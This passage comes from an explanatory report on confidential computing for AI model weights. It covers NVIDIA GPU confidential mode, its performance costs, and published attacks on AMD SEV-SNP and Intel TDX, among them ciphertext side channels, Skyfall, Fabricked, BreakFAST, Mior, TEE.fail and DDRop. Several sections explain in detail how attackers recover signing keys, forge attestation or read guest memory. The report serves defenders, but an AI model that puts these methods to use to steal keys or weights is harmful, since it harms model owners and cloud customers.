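The tampering risks are harder to assess. The host cannot alter commands without breaking their encryption or signatures, but it may be able to interfere with the order in which they run. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity, and did not turn it into an attack on a model. A forged signal from the scrubbing channel could also make the driver treat memory as erased before it has been. But SEC2 also wipes the memory on a reset, before the host can see it, which should limit the damage.

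The researchers could not trace the CUDA path, which matters most for the weights. They saw CUDA fetch session keys for the copy engines and inferred that it encrypts bulk data with them. Asad and Grunseid later showed directly that CUDA encrypts bulk copies in one direction, from the GPU to the CPU. They copied 8.25 gibibytes from a Blackwell GPU and recorded OpenSSL decrypting 8.44 gibibytes in 17,505 calls. It is still unknown whether the CUDA path exposes queue pointers or other details, as the other paths do.

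The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper doesn't mention a reply. They note that newer drivers have two separate keys for memory scrubbing, whereas older ones reused a general key. One of the two keys was still unused, and the researchers suggest that NVIDIA may intend to use it to encrypt the scrubbing commands. To fix the problems they found, they propose encrypting the headers and pointers as well as the contents, and making transfer times independent of size.

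### Why the CPU can undo the GPU's protection

Ordinary key release sends K to the confidential virtual machine, not to the GPU. An attacker who breaks the CPU's TEE can take K, or the decrypted weights, before the GPU receives anything. If the weights have already reached the GPU, the attacker can use the driver inside the virtual machine to copy them back, since the driver holds the session keys. The GPU would carry out the request because it is designed to execute that virtual machine's commands.

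The same attacker can also falsify the GPU check, because the software that performs it runs in the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine undermines the GPU's protection, and they cite several published attacks on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

This dependence weakens one of the goals in NVIDIA's white paper, which is to prevent interposers on PCIe and on the CPU's memory connections from leaking data. NVIDIA encrypts PCIe traffic but relies on the CPU maker to protect memory, and AMD excludes attacks by devices on the memory bus. For AMD processors, the white paper requires only SEV, an older technology, and recommends SEV-SNP, which adds protection against memory tampering. A developer should require SEV-SNP on AMD processors before releasing keys.

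Management software can weaken the virtual machine without any attack on the CPU. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, lets its administrator open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read what is there (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). The paper's design releases keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and turns off the functions that would let the administrator dump the application's memory. It added no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine and GPU, but it still relies on the CPU's TEE.

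To remove the CPU from the trusted computing base, a developer would have to give K to the accelerator itself. The accelerator would send its own attestation report to the key server, receive K encrypted under its own public key, and decrypt the weights on arrival, so the host would handle only ciphertext. The accelerator would also have to verify every program and command. Otherwise, the host could use a command to make it copy the weights out.

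*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani et al., 2023) describes a design for Graphcore's AI processors that puts the root of trust and the encryption engines on the accelerator and does not need a TEE on the CPU. Graphcore's processors are not GPUs, however, and outside researchers have found NVIDIA's closed hardware much harder to change. Graviton (2018) proposed altering the GPU's command processor but could be tested only in emulation, according to Gu and colleagues. SAGE (2023) avoided new hardware but used Intel's SGX to check the GPU, so its security still depended on a CPU TEE.

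NVIDIA's newest option, Confidential Bare Metal, gives the model's owner more control over the CPU, but the owner must still trust that CPU. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the launch to 21 October 2026. The owner gets a dedicated server in someone else's data centre, with no shared virtual machines, and runs and verifies its software directly. This removes the cloud provider's hypervisor, but the software still runs on a CPU in a building that someone else controls.

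### What the protection costs

Confidential mode slows a GPU in two main ways. First, the CPU sends the GPU a stream of small jobs, and each one now passes through an encrypted command channel. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured this on NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip. The time to submit a job rose from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, an increase of 12.25. When they served the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, the software submitted about 185 jobs for each step of generating text, which predicts a delay of

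185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 ms

per step. They measured 2.28 milliseconds, which lengthened the step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Serving software can avoid most of this delay by combining many small jobs into one.

Second, encrypting NVLink traffic slows data exchange between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent. Software can reduce the traffic but cannot remove this slowdown. Computation hardly slows down.

Other 2026 benchmarks give widely different totals. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested the Hopper H100, and Schambach and colleagues tested the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (July 2026) covers the B300, an improved Blackwell chip. In the table, a model's size is its total parameter count, and a token is a word or part of a word.

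| Chip | Model and workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B (7 billion) | 17.7% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion) | 21.1% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion), 128 tokens in and out | 62.8% for one request at a time, 35.0% for 64 | Schambach and colleagues |
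| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B (8 billion), 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B (72 billion), ten combinations of input and output length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion), 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, modified software | The same | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
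| B300 | Qwen3.5-397B (397 billion), 14 combinations of length and load | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |

The software affected performance more than the chip did in the B200 tests. The standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, waited for each token to travel back from the GPU before starting the next step. Moving that transfer to a separate worker let it overlap with the next step again. A developer who tried confidential mode on unmodified software could conclude that the mode itself cuts the GPU's output by a third.

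NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of its 14 settings reached that level. The median loss was still small, at 3.5%, and Confidential.ai's results are in the same range.

Given these figures, lost performance is not a good reason to leave the feature off when a developer serves a large model on a single Blackwell server with tuned software. The loss is larger for short answers, because the GPUs do most of their encrypted communication while processing the prompt. On eight B200s, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 was 14.4 per cent for 256-token answers and 1.1 per cent for 2,048-token answers in the same series of tests. Loading the weights is also slower. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes a second over the encrypted PCIe link in different tests, against 51.6 without encryption. But the weights normally cross that link once and then stay in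 the GPU.

The slowdown is larger in training because the GPUs exchange data constantly. On eight B200s, each training step took 13 per cent longer for a 41-billion-parameter model and 11 per cent longer for a 43-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its network for each token. With a less precise number format that normally saves time, the slowdown for the 41-billion-parameter model rose to 24 per cent. A developer may well hesitate to accept an 11 to 13 per cent slowdown on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

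The largest models can need more than one server, and confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that GPUs in different servers normally use. The data has to travel through both servers' CPUs and bounce buffers instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay. A newer standard, TDISP, would let a confidential virtual machine give a GPU or network card access to its private memory, which would remove the bounce buffers and restore direct transfers. Blackwell has the hardware for TDISP, but the CPU, firmware and drivers must support it too, and the systems that Asad and Grunseid tested in June 2026 did not.

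## Can someone who controls only the server's software get in?

On AMD's server processors, someone who controls only the software can get in. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published at least six attacks that break AMD's SEV-SNP through software alone. Every attack requires control of the hypervisor, and some also require control of the firmware that starts the computer. A rogue cloud administrator has this control. A software attack has also broken Intel's TDX, although outsiders find TDX harder to study.

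These attacks also threaten models that run on GPUs, because the weights pass through the CPU first. Some attacks collect information that leaks past intact protections. Others corrupt the protections while the processor sets them up or manages them.

### What encrypted memory gives away

SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from writing to a guest's encrypted memory, but in its ordinary mode the hypervisor can still read the ciphertext. Wilke's doctoral thesis contrasts this with Intel's SGX and TDX, which block host software from both reading the ciphertext and writing to the memory.

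AMD and Intel both use deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If the ciphertext instead changed unpredictably with every write, reading it would reveal little. AMD and Intel chose deterministic encryption for speed. A processor has to decrypt any block of memory independently of the others, and using a counter to change the ciphertext with each write would need extra space and time.

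Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, describe the calculation. To store a value v at address a, the processor computes a mask s from the address, then the ciphertext c:

s = T(a)

c = P(v ⊕ s) ⊕ s

T is a fixed function, P is encryption under the guest's key, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit, as before. The formula has no term that changes from one write to the next.

This example uses four-bit blocks, though real ones are 16 bytes long. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose a network applies it to −3, −1, 5 and −2 in turn and writes each result to the same address, where the mask s is 0110.

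| Write | Input to ReLU | Value v | v ⊕ s | After encryption P | Ciphertext c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0000 | 0110 | 1011 | 1101 |
| 2 | −1 | 0000 | 0110 | 1011 | 1101 |
| 3 | 5 | 0101 | 0011 | 1000 | 1110 |
| 4 | −2 | 0000 | 0110 | 1011 | 1101 |

An attacker who controls the hypervisor can read only the last column. They cannot decrypt 1101, but they can tell that writes 1, 2 and 4 stored the same value. If they suspect that the values are outputs of a ReLU, they can guess that this value is zero and that none of the three inputs was positive. This kind of leak is called a ciphertext side channel.

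Cryptographic keys were the first target. In *CIPHERLEAKS* (2021), Li, Zhang and colleagues used the channel to break cryptographic code on AMD's SEV, even though the code was written to take the same time whatever the key. Such code often writes values that depend directly on single bits of the key, so each repeat or change can reveal a bit.

### Rebuilding a model from repeated ciphertext

A model is harder to steal than a key. Its weights are already in memory when it starts to run and the program does not write them again, so the repeats come only from intermediate results such as the ReLU outputs above. These results reveal the weights only partially and indirectly. A few wrong values among millions can also ruin a model.

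Yuan and colleagues therefore did not try to recover the exact weights. They aimed for a substitute model that does the same job, in three steps:

1. The attacker trains many small models on tasks with the same type of input as the victim, such as photographs, and records the pattern of repeated ciphertext that each one produces.
2. The attacker trains a hyper-network, which is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. It learns to turn a pattern of repeats into weights that perform the matching task.
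3. The attacker records the victim model as it runs, and the hyper-network turns the recording into a substitute.

The attacker does not need to query the victim model or know its structure. One recorded run is enough if the model chooses between two classes, but attacking a ten-class model takes at least ten runs, one for each class.

| Victim model | Task | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
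|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Chest X-rays, two classes | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Vision Transformer | Handwritten digits, two classes | 94–98% | 91–97% |
| ResNet | Small photographs, two classes | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| ResNet | Photographs, ten classes | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| ResNet | The same, with 21 substitutes voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 77 to 97 per cent for more than 8,000 sets of recovered weights, which leaves out the weakest row of its results. But even a poor substitute can save an attacker work. When the researchers started from one, they matched the victim's accuracy with about 15 per cent as many queries as the victim had training examples, compared with at least 80 per cent when they started from nothing.

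The experiments were partly simulated because the most precise tool for recording ciphertext did not yet run on AMD's current firmware. The researchers simulated its recordings for every model except the Vision Transformer. They report that real and simulated recordings matched on programs for which they could produce both, and that the attack still worked when 63 of every 64 writes were missing. For the Vision Transformer, they used a coarser tool on AMD's hardware, but they assumed that the TEE protected only the model's attention layers and that the attacker already had all its other weights.

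None of this comes close to stealing a large language model. The hyper-network outputs one number for each weight in the substitute, so it would have to be larger than the model it was copying to produce a trillion-parameter substitute. An article in Computer Architecture Today calls exact recovery of large models through side channels practically impossible. Yuan and colleagues attacked models running on a CPU, whereas a confidential GPU keeps most intermediate results in GPU memory, where the hypervisor cannot read even the ciphertext.

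For a large model, the ciphertext side channel is more dangerous as a way to steal K than as a way to steal the weights K unlocks, because K is far smaller. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) made the channel more powerful by having the hypervisor move encrypted pages to new addresses. This let them test guesses about a page's contents and recover keys and passwords.

AMD responded with ciphertext hiding, an optional SEV-SNP feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory. This brings SEV-SNP closer to Intel's TDX and should defeat the software versions of these attacks, which rely on comparing ciphertext. But both AMD's and Intel's memory encryption remains deterministic, so someone who attaches an interposer to the memory can still look for repeated ciphertext.

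Developers can also reduce the leak themselves. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to a model's intermediate results before the program writes them to memory. Equal values would then rarely produce equal ciphertext, and models usually tolerate the small errors that noise introduces. They did not test how well this works.

Performance features can still leak information. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to researchers who spied on virtual machines through the controls that divide cache and memory bandwidth between them. AMD places these attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

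### Skyfall and the data left in a cache

Ciphertext hiding does not protect data inside the processor, which keeps recently used data unencrypted in a cache (a small, fast memory on the chip). Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, reads the data a confidential virtual machine leaves in that cache.

The attack exploits a shortcut in AMD's cache. A piece of data can sit in any of several slots, and checking them all would take time, so the processor predicts the slot from a short hash of the address. When two addresses have the same hash, the processor may briefly use data from the wrong slot before it checks the full address and discards the result. The discarded work still affects how long later instructions take, and an attacker can measure the difference.

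AMD disclosed this kind of leak in July 2025 under the name Transient Scheduler Attacks. At that time, researchers knew that the processor hashed the virtual addresses ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* showed that the processor also hashes physical and internal addresses, which let the team reach data that no ordinary program can address. The team could also read AMD's decrypted microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor.

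To collect a virtual machine's data, the hypervisor makes the virtual machine fail just as it is about to run. By then, the processor has copied part of the virtual machine's saved state into the cache, and it skips the usual clean-up after the failure. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team recovered the contents of a virtual machine's registers, the small stores that hold the values a processor is working on. They also recovered a disk-encryption key from one test machine.

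The key was easier to steal in the test than it would be in practice, because the team changed the guest's operating system to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not make that change without altering the measurement. The team says a hypervisor could instead use an existing tool to advance the guest one step at a time until the key appeared. Skyfall is too limited to copy a large model's weights, but an attacker could use it to steal K.

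### The table that records who owns each page

The more powerful attacks target a single data structure, the Reverse Map Table. SEV-SNP divides memory into 4-kilobyte pages, and the table records which virtual machine owns each page and what others may do with it. When software tries to use a page, the processor checks the table and refuses access if the owner does not match.

A separate processor on the same chip, the Platform Security Processor, fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts. This processor, whose firmware AMD controls, is the root of trust for the whole system. It also holds the memory-encryption keys and signs attestation reports.

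The table sits in ordinary memory and is protected by its own entries, some of which cover the pages where it is stored. At start-up, those entries do not yet exist. *RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited that gap on all three generations of AMD processors that support SEV-SNP (Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5). The attack needed only a single write to the table at the right moment, according to The Hacker News (2025). AMD released fixes in October 2025.

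An attacker who controls the table also controls a page that the security processor keeps for each guest. That page stores the guest's measurement, which goes into attestation reports, and a setting that determines whether the host may debug the guest. The security processor encrypts the page but does not check whether someone has altered it. Only the table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting it.

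An attacker can use this in two ways, and both satisfy every condition for key release:

- **Debugging after attestation.** The attacker starts the approved image and lets the key server release K. The attacker then switches on debugging and asks the security processor to decrypt the guest's memory. The attestation report was true when the chip signed it.
- **A false measurement.** The attacker starts an altered image and replaces its measurement m′ with the approved value m. The chip signs a report with the right challenge and the right measurement, and the key server gives K to the altered program.

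### Misrouting the security processor

After RMPocalypse, researchers at ETH Zurich found several more ways to undermine the table, which they call interconnect corruption attacks (XCA). These target the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries data between the cores, the memory and attached devices. AMD designed the network when everyone trusted the hypervisor and the start-up firmware to configure it. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, yet both can still change some of the routes data takes through the network.

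Schlüter, Wech and Shinde published the first of these attacks in *FABRICKED* (2026). The network has one set of routing rules for memory and another for devices. An attacker cannot change the memory rules, but can change the device rules by modifying the UEFI, the firmware that starts the computer. The researchers found that requests from the security processor follow the device rules first, even when they are meant for memory.

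They therefore wrote a device rule that covered the table's addresses. When the security processor tried to fill in the table, the network sent its writes to a place where no device received them. SEV-SNP still started without an error. The table kept the contents that the hypervisor had put there, including entries that let the hypervisor change the table later.

To switch on debugging, the researchers had to change one encrypted bit without knowing the key. They overwrote the block that contained it with arbitrary ciphertext, which decrypts to the desired bit about half the time, and tried again if it did not. The expected number of tries is

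1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2

and they measured an average of 1.97 over 1,006 experiments. An average attack took 1.59 milliseconds, and the guest could not detect the failed tries.

*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) corrupts a different part of the processor and leaves the table unchanged. The researchers placed the control registers of an internal component at addresses that normally belong to memory, then had the security processor carry out a routine operation at those addresses. Its writes went to the registers, which the security processor has permission to change and the hypervisor does not. They used this to switch off the check that stops devices from reaching a guest's memory. A device under the hypervisor's control could then read and write that memory freely.

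Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, found that a hypervisor can also stop the security processor from reading data in the main cores' caches. The security processor and the main cores then work from different versions of the same memory. This again let the researchers read and write inside a guest that had passed attestation.

Mior, an attack from November 2026, targeted the same table. The Hacker News reports that the security processor's writes went to the memory of a graphics card that the researchers controlled. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return what it had received. Start-up finished normally, but part of the real table stayed empty, including the entry that protects the table itself. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the flaw as another failure of the same network, but the fix for Fabricked does not address it.

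| Attack | Processors tested | What the attacker controls | Success | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Hypervisor and UEFI | 100% | Forges the measurement, or switches on debugging afterwards |
| BreakFAST | EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Hypervisor | 100%, in 1 to 25 milliseconds | The same |
| Staleus | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | 100% | Gives access to a guest that has passed attestation |
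| Mior | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | Hypervisor, UEFI and a PCIe device such as a graphics card | All 1,000 attempts to read and write a guest's memory | Forges the measurement, or switches on debugging afterwards |

Mior worked with ciphertext hiding switched on. This feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but Mior makes the security processor decrypt the memory first.

Fabricked and Mior require control of the UEFI firmware, which limits who could use them. Some manufacturers' motherboards accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, but the researchers chose a board that accepts any firmware. Large cloud providers often design their own boards, so a dishonest provider could install any firmware it liked. An intruder who has broken into the hypervisor, or an administrator without access to firmware, might not be able to do so. BreakFAST requires control of only the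 hypervisor, so many more insiders could use it. Mior also requires a graphics card, which a server built for AI is likely to have.

The researchers did not steal an AI model in any of these tests, but someone who can read all of a guest's memory can read K and any weights in it.

### Is Intel's TDX any safer?

Software attacks have broken TDX too. In *HECKLER*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) attacked both TDX and SEV-SNP with false interrupts. An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor stop its current program and run a short piece of code called a handler. The hypervisor delivers interrupts to its guests, and some handlers change values that the interrupted program relies on. A hypervisor could therefore change what a program inside the guest did next by sending the right interrupt at the right moment.

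Heckler exploits how the guest's operating system responds to the host, which Intel's hardware does not control. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* reported patches for Linux. A customer can install such a patch without the cloud provider's help, and the new image's measurement will prove the patch is there. A customer cannot fix flaws in the processor's own firmware this way.

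TDX resists ciphertext side channels better by default, but the attacks on AMD's internal network do not show that Intel's is stronger. The Fabricked team considered Intel first, but soon gave up because Intel's method of checking the network is secret. AMD publishes much of its firmware's source code and documentation, which gave the researchers somewhere to start. When Google reviewed TDX, it examined the threat from a malicious UEFI and found no weakness, but complained about the same lack of information. XCA says it is an open question whether Intel's or Arm's chips have flaws similar to BreakFAST's.

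One research group found all of the published attacks on AMD's network, so the number of attacks depends heavily on where that group chose to look. A developer who switched from AMD to Intel because of these attacks would be leaving a design with known, repaired flaws for one that outsiders have examined less. The switch might still be right, but the number of published attacks is weak evidence for it.

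### What a patch repairs, and how a customer can tell

A patch usually closes one route and leaves the underlying design unchanged. Fabricked had two causes. The security processor did not check that the UEFI had locked the routing rules, and its requests followed the device rules instead of the memory rules. New firmware can add the missing check, but the researchers could not tell whether fixing the second cause requires a new generation of processors. They also call their simplest fixes for BreakFAST a stop-gap, and argue that the network has too many interacting parts for anyone to test or verify them all.

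A patch is also not enough if an attacker obtained K before the update. The developer then has to encrypt the weights under a new key and delete the old ciphertext, and even that does not help if the attacker has already copied the weights.

Customers remained exposed for months after AMD learned of the flaws. Researchers reported Fabricked on 3 August 2025, and it became public in April 2026. For BreakFAST, the time from report to publication was 228 days, from 26 September 2025 to 12 May 2026. Customers were exposed for longer than these periods, because the flaws existed before anyone reported them. Mior, for example, also worked on firmware that predates the Fabricked fix.

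Some fixes for the November 2026 attacks came after publication. AMD lists security-processor firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall, both dated 12 August. But it planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Server makers then have to turn this firmware into updates for their own machines, and cloud providers have to install them.

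Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the people who run the affected machines can repair them, but in confidential computing those people are the possible attackers. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do in order to install the patch. With Fabricked, the researchers told only AMD and left the company to coordinate the rest.

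Tom's Hardware reports that AMD issued patches for Fabricked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, and advises customers to ask their provider whether it has updated its firmware. This advice is reasonable for customers worried about outside intruders, but it doesn't help those who distrust the provider, because a dishonest provider can falsely claim to have installed the update.

The SEV-SNP attestation report provides a better check because it includes version numbers for the security processor's firmware and for the microcode. The chip also derives its signing key partly from these versions, so outdated firmware should not be able to sign as a newer version. In the false reports in Fabricked and Mior, the measurement was changed but the versions were not. A developer can therefore add a fourth condition for releasing K, that both versions are at least as new as the latest fixes.

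This condition works only if someone keeps the minimum versions up to date, and only for fixes that change the version numbers. SEV-SNP does not measure the server's UEFI, so a fix made only there would not appear in the attestation report. The condition also could not have helped during the 228 days before BreakFAST became public, because customers did not know which version to require.

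## What can someone do with a few minutes at the server?

Someone who can open a server for a few minutes and also controls its host software can get past the memory encryption on current Intel and AMD processors. They fit an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic. Replacing memory modules is routine work for a data-centre technician.

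Researchers have shown two such attacks on DDR5, the type of memory in today's servers. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extracted a key that Intel's attestation depends on. DDRop, published in September 2026, made a genuine Intel processor attest to a false measurement. Either attack is enough to obtain K, the key to a model's weights, from a key server that accepts any genuine Intel chip.

### The first attacks on the memory link

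The first of these attacks, BadRAM, came in 2024 and needed no interposer. Every memory module carries a small chip that records the module's size. The BadRAM researchers changed that record to make the module appear larger than it was, which caused two addresses to lead to the same memory cell. An attacker could then use one address to reach data that SEV-SNP was protecting at the other. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reported that the equipment cost under $10 and that the team could fake attestation reports and plant backdoors in protected virtual machines. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10, and lists the firmware that fixes it.

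Intel's and AMD's processors check for such duplicate addresses at boot. Battering RAM (2025) evaded this check with an interposer that behaves normally while the server starts, then reroutes the address lines so that two addresses share a memory cell. The researchers could then read and write SGX memory freely on Intel machines and falsify attestation on AMD machines. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, put the interposer's cost at under $50.

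The interposer in WireTap, also from 2025, only read memory traffic and did not alter it. For under $1,000 and in under 45 minutes, the researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel server and used it to forge SGX reports, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual. They used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data inside TEEs, and the network sent them the secret seed that its machines share. A key server that received a forged report would send K in much the same way.

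Battering RAM and WireTap both worked on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. They left open the possibility that DDR5, which newer servers use, would be too fast and too expensive to tap.

### TEE.fail and the stolen signing key

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a DDR5 interposer that hobbyists can assemble for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The team bought second-hand parts and used tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, the analyser could not keep up with the memory, so the team slowed the memory's clock.

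The attack also requires control of the host's operating system. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, which gives 16 channels of traffic, and the equipment can monitor only one. The researchers changed the host's kernel so that the data they wanted would travel on that channel. They also emptied the cache to force the processor to use the memory, and controlled the protected program's progress to record at the right moment.

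The attack targeted an Intel-signed program that runs in an SGX enclave on each server. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on this one program, which holds a private key that Intel has certified.

To sign a message, such a program picks a new secret number k and multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by it. The program saves time by preparing a table of small multiples of the point. It then cuts k into short pieces and fetches the table entry for each piece. Because the memory encryption is deterministic, each entry produces a recognisable ciphertext, and the researchers compiled a dictionary of them. Suppose each piece is two bits long and the dictionary looks like this:

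| Piece of k | Ciphertext of the matching entry |
|---|---|
| 00 | 9C |
| 01 | 41 |
| 10 | E7 |
| 11 | 2B |

If the interposer records 2B, 41, 41 and E7, then k is 11 01 01 10. The attacker has not decrypted anything.

The private key d follows from k by algebra. In ECDSA, the signature scheme involved, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod q

Here z is a hash of the signed message and q is a public constant. Solving for d gives

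d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod q

Anyone who has the message and its signature knows everything on the right-hand side except k. One recorded signature was therefore enough to recover an Intel attestation key.

AMD's ciphertext hiding does not stop this kind of attack, because it blocks only the hypervisor, while the interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires outside the processor. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL as it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding. This result is narrower than the one on Intel, because the keys belonged to a program in the guest rather than to the attestation system.

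The Intel machines had every available update, and Intel's checking service rated them "UpToDate", its highest level of trust. With the stolen key, the researchers could sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says they forged a TDX report full of nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at the highest level. Such a report can satisfy the whole rule for releasing K. Requiring a minimum firmware version, the fourth condition suggested for AMD, would not help either, because the stolen key comes from a machine with current firmware.

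This means people other than technicians could carry out the attack. An outsider could buy a TDX server, extract its key at home and send a forged report to the developer's key server. The outsider would still need the encrypted weights and access to the key server, but the guards at the developer's data centre would never see the attack.

A technician at the developer's own server could more directly steal K from memory while the approved program uses it. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret Network in a similar way. They ignored attestation and read a private key belonging to one machine's enclave, which gave them the master key for the entire network.

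Estimates of the time needed range from three minutes, according to Schneier, to about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

### Passing NVIDIA's check without a protected GPU

The stolen Intel key also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, although the researchers did not break an NVIDIA chip. A GPU's attestation report proves that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. The remote user relies on the confidential virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is the one doing the work, and relies on the CPU's report to show that the virtual machine is genuine. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the attack has three steps:

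1. The attacker obtains a real attestation report from a confidential GPU in another computer.
2. The attacker forges a TDX report which states that the approved software is running in a TEE, and presents the two reports together.
3. The user accepts both and sends the work, which runs on an ordinary machine with no TEE at all.

Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, Phala Network's kit for moving existing programs into TDX. They ran two applications without protection, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, and still passed NVIDIA's attestation. In both cases the user would have seen a valid result from the GPU check.

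The attacker could also steal the model, which is worse for its owner than a false certificate. The key server would send K to a machine that the attacker fully controls, and the attacker could then decrypt and copy the weights. NVIDIA cannot prevent this by changing only the GPU's report, because the false statement comes from the CPU's side. A key server that sent K directly to the accelerator, as in the Graphcore design, would not depend on the CPU's report.

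### DDRop and the missing freshness

TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX all lack freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written. Suppose a program's memory holds the value 7 and the program writes 9. If an attacker stops the write from reaching memory, the next read returns the old ciphertext, which decrypts correctly to 7.

The PC version of SGX did protect against such replays, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while server versions support up to a terabyte. The usual way to prevent replays is to keep a counter for every block of memory and increase it at each write. An attacker could roll back the counters too, so the processor protects them with a tree of hashes and keeps the top of the tree inside the chip.

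The tree takes up more space and slows more reads as memory grows. Suppose each 64-byte block has an eight-byte counter, and each hash covers eight entries from the level below. For 512 megabytes of memory, the counters take up 64 megabytes and the tree has about eight levels. For a terabyte, they take up 128 gigabytes and the tree has about 12 levels. Much less of the larger tree fits in the processor's cache, so more reads need extra trips to memory. The Battering RAM researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say that Intel and AMD left freshness out so they could protect larger memories.

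De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited that omission in *DDRop*. Their interposer makes a memory module reject a write command, then hides the module's error report from the processor, which continues as if the write had succeeded. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. A new attacker can skip most of the development because the team released the board designs and controller software.

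Unlike the equipment for TEE.fail, the DDRop board is compact and runs at the memory's full speed, so a slowed clock no longer reveals it. An attacker needs one short visit to install it and then works entirely in software, with control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

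On TDX, the researchers attacked the page tables, which translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical memory locations. TDX encrypts these tables and lets only its own trusted firmware, the TDX module, change them. When the host adds a page to a table, the module fills that page with empty entries. The interposer drops those writes, so the page keeps old ciphertext that the attacker has prepared. That ciphertext decrypts into entries that point wherever the attacker chooses. The method worked every time and let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any physical address on the server. It does not require a bug in the victim's software.

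De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways. In the first, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode. As in Fabricked, they overwrote the encrypted setting without knowing its key, so each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of setting the right bit. They then copied the victim's memory in plaintext and put the original ciphertext back, so the victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged. If the victim were serving a model, that memory could contain K and any weights on their way to the GPU.

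This attack works only in TDX's weaker mode, logical integrity, which is the default. The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, detects a write made under another virtual machine's key, so an owner who requires that mode prevents this attack.

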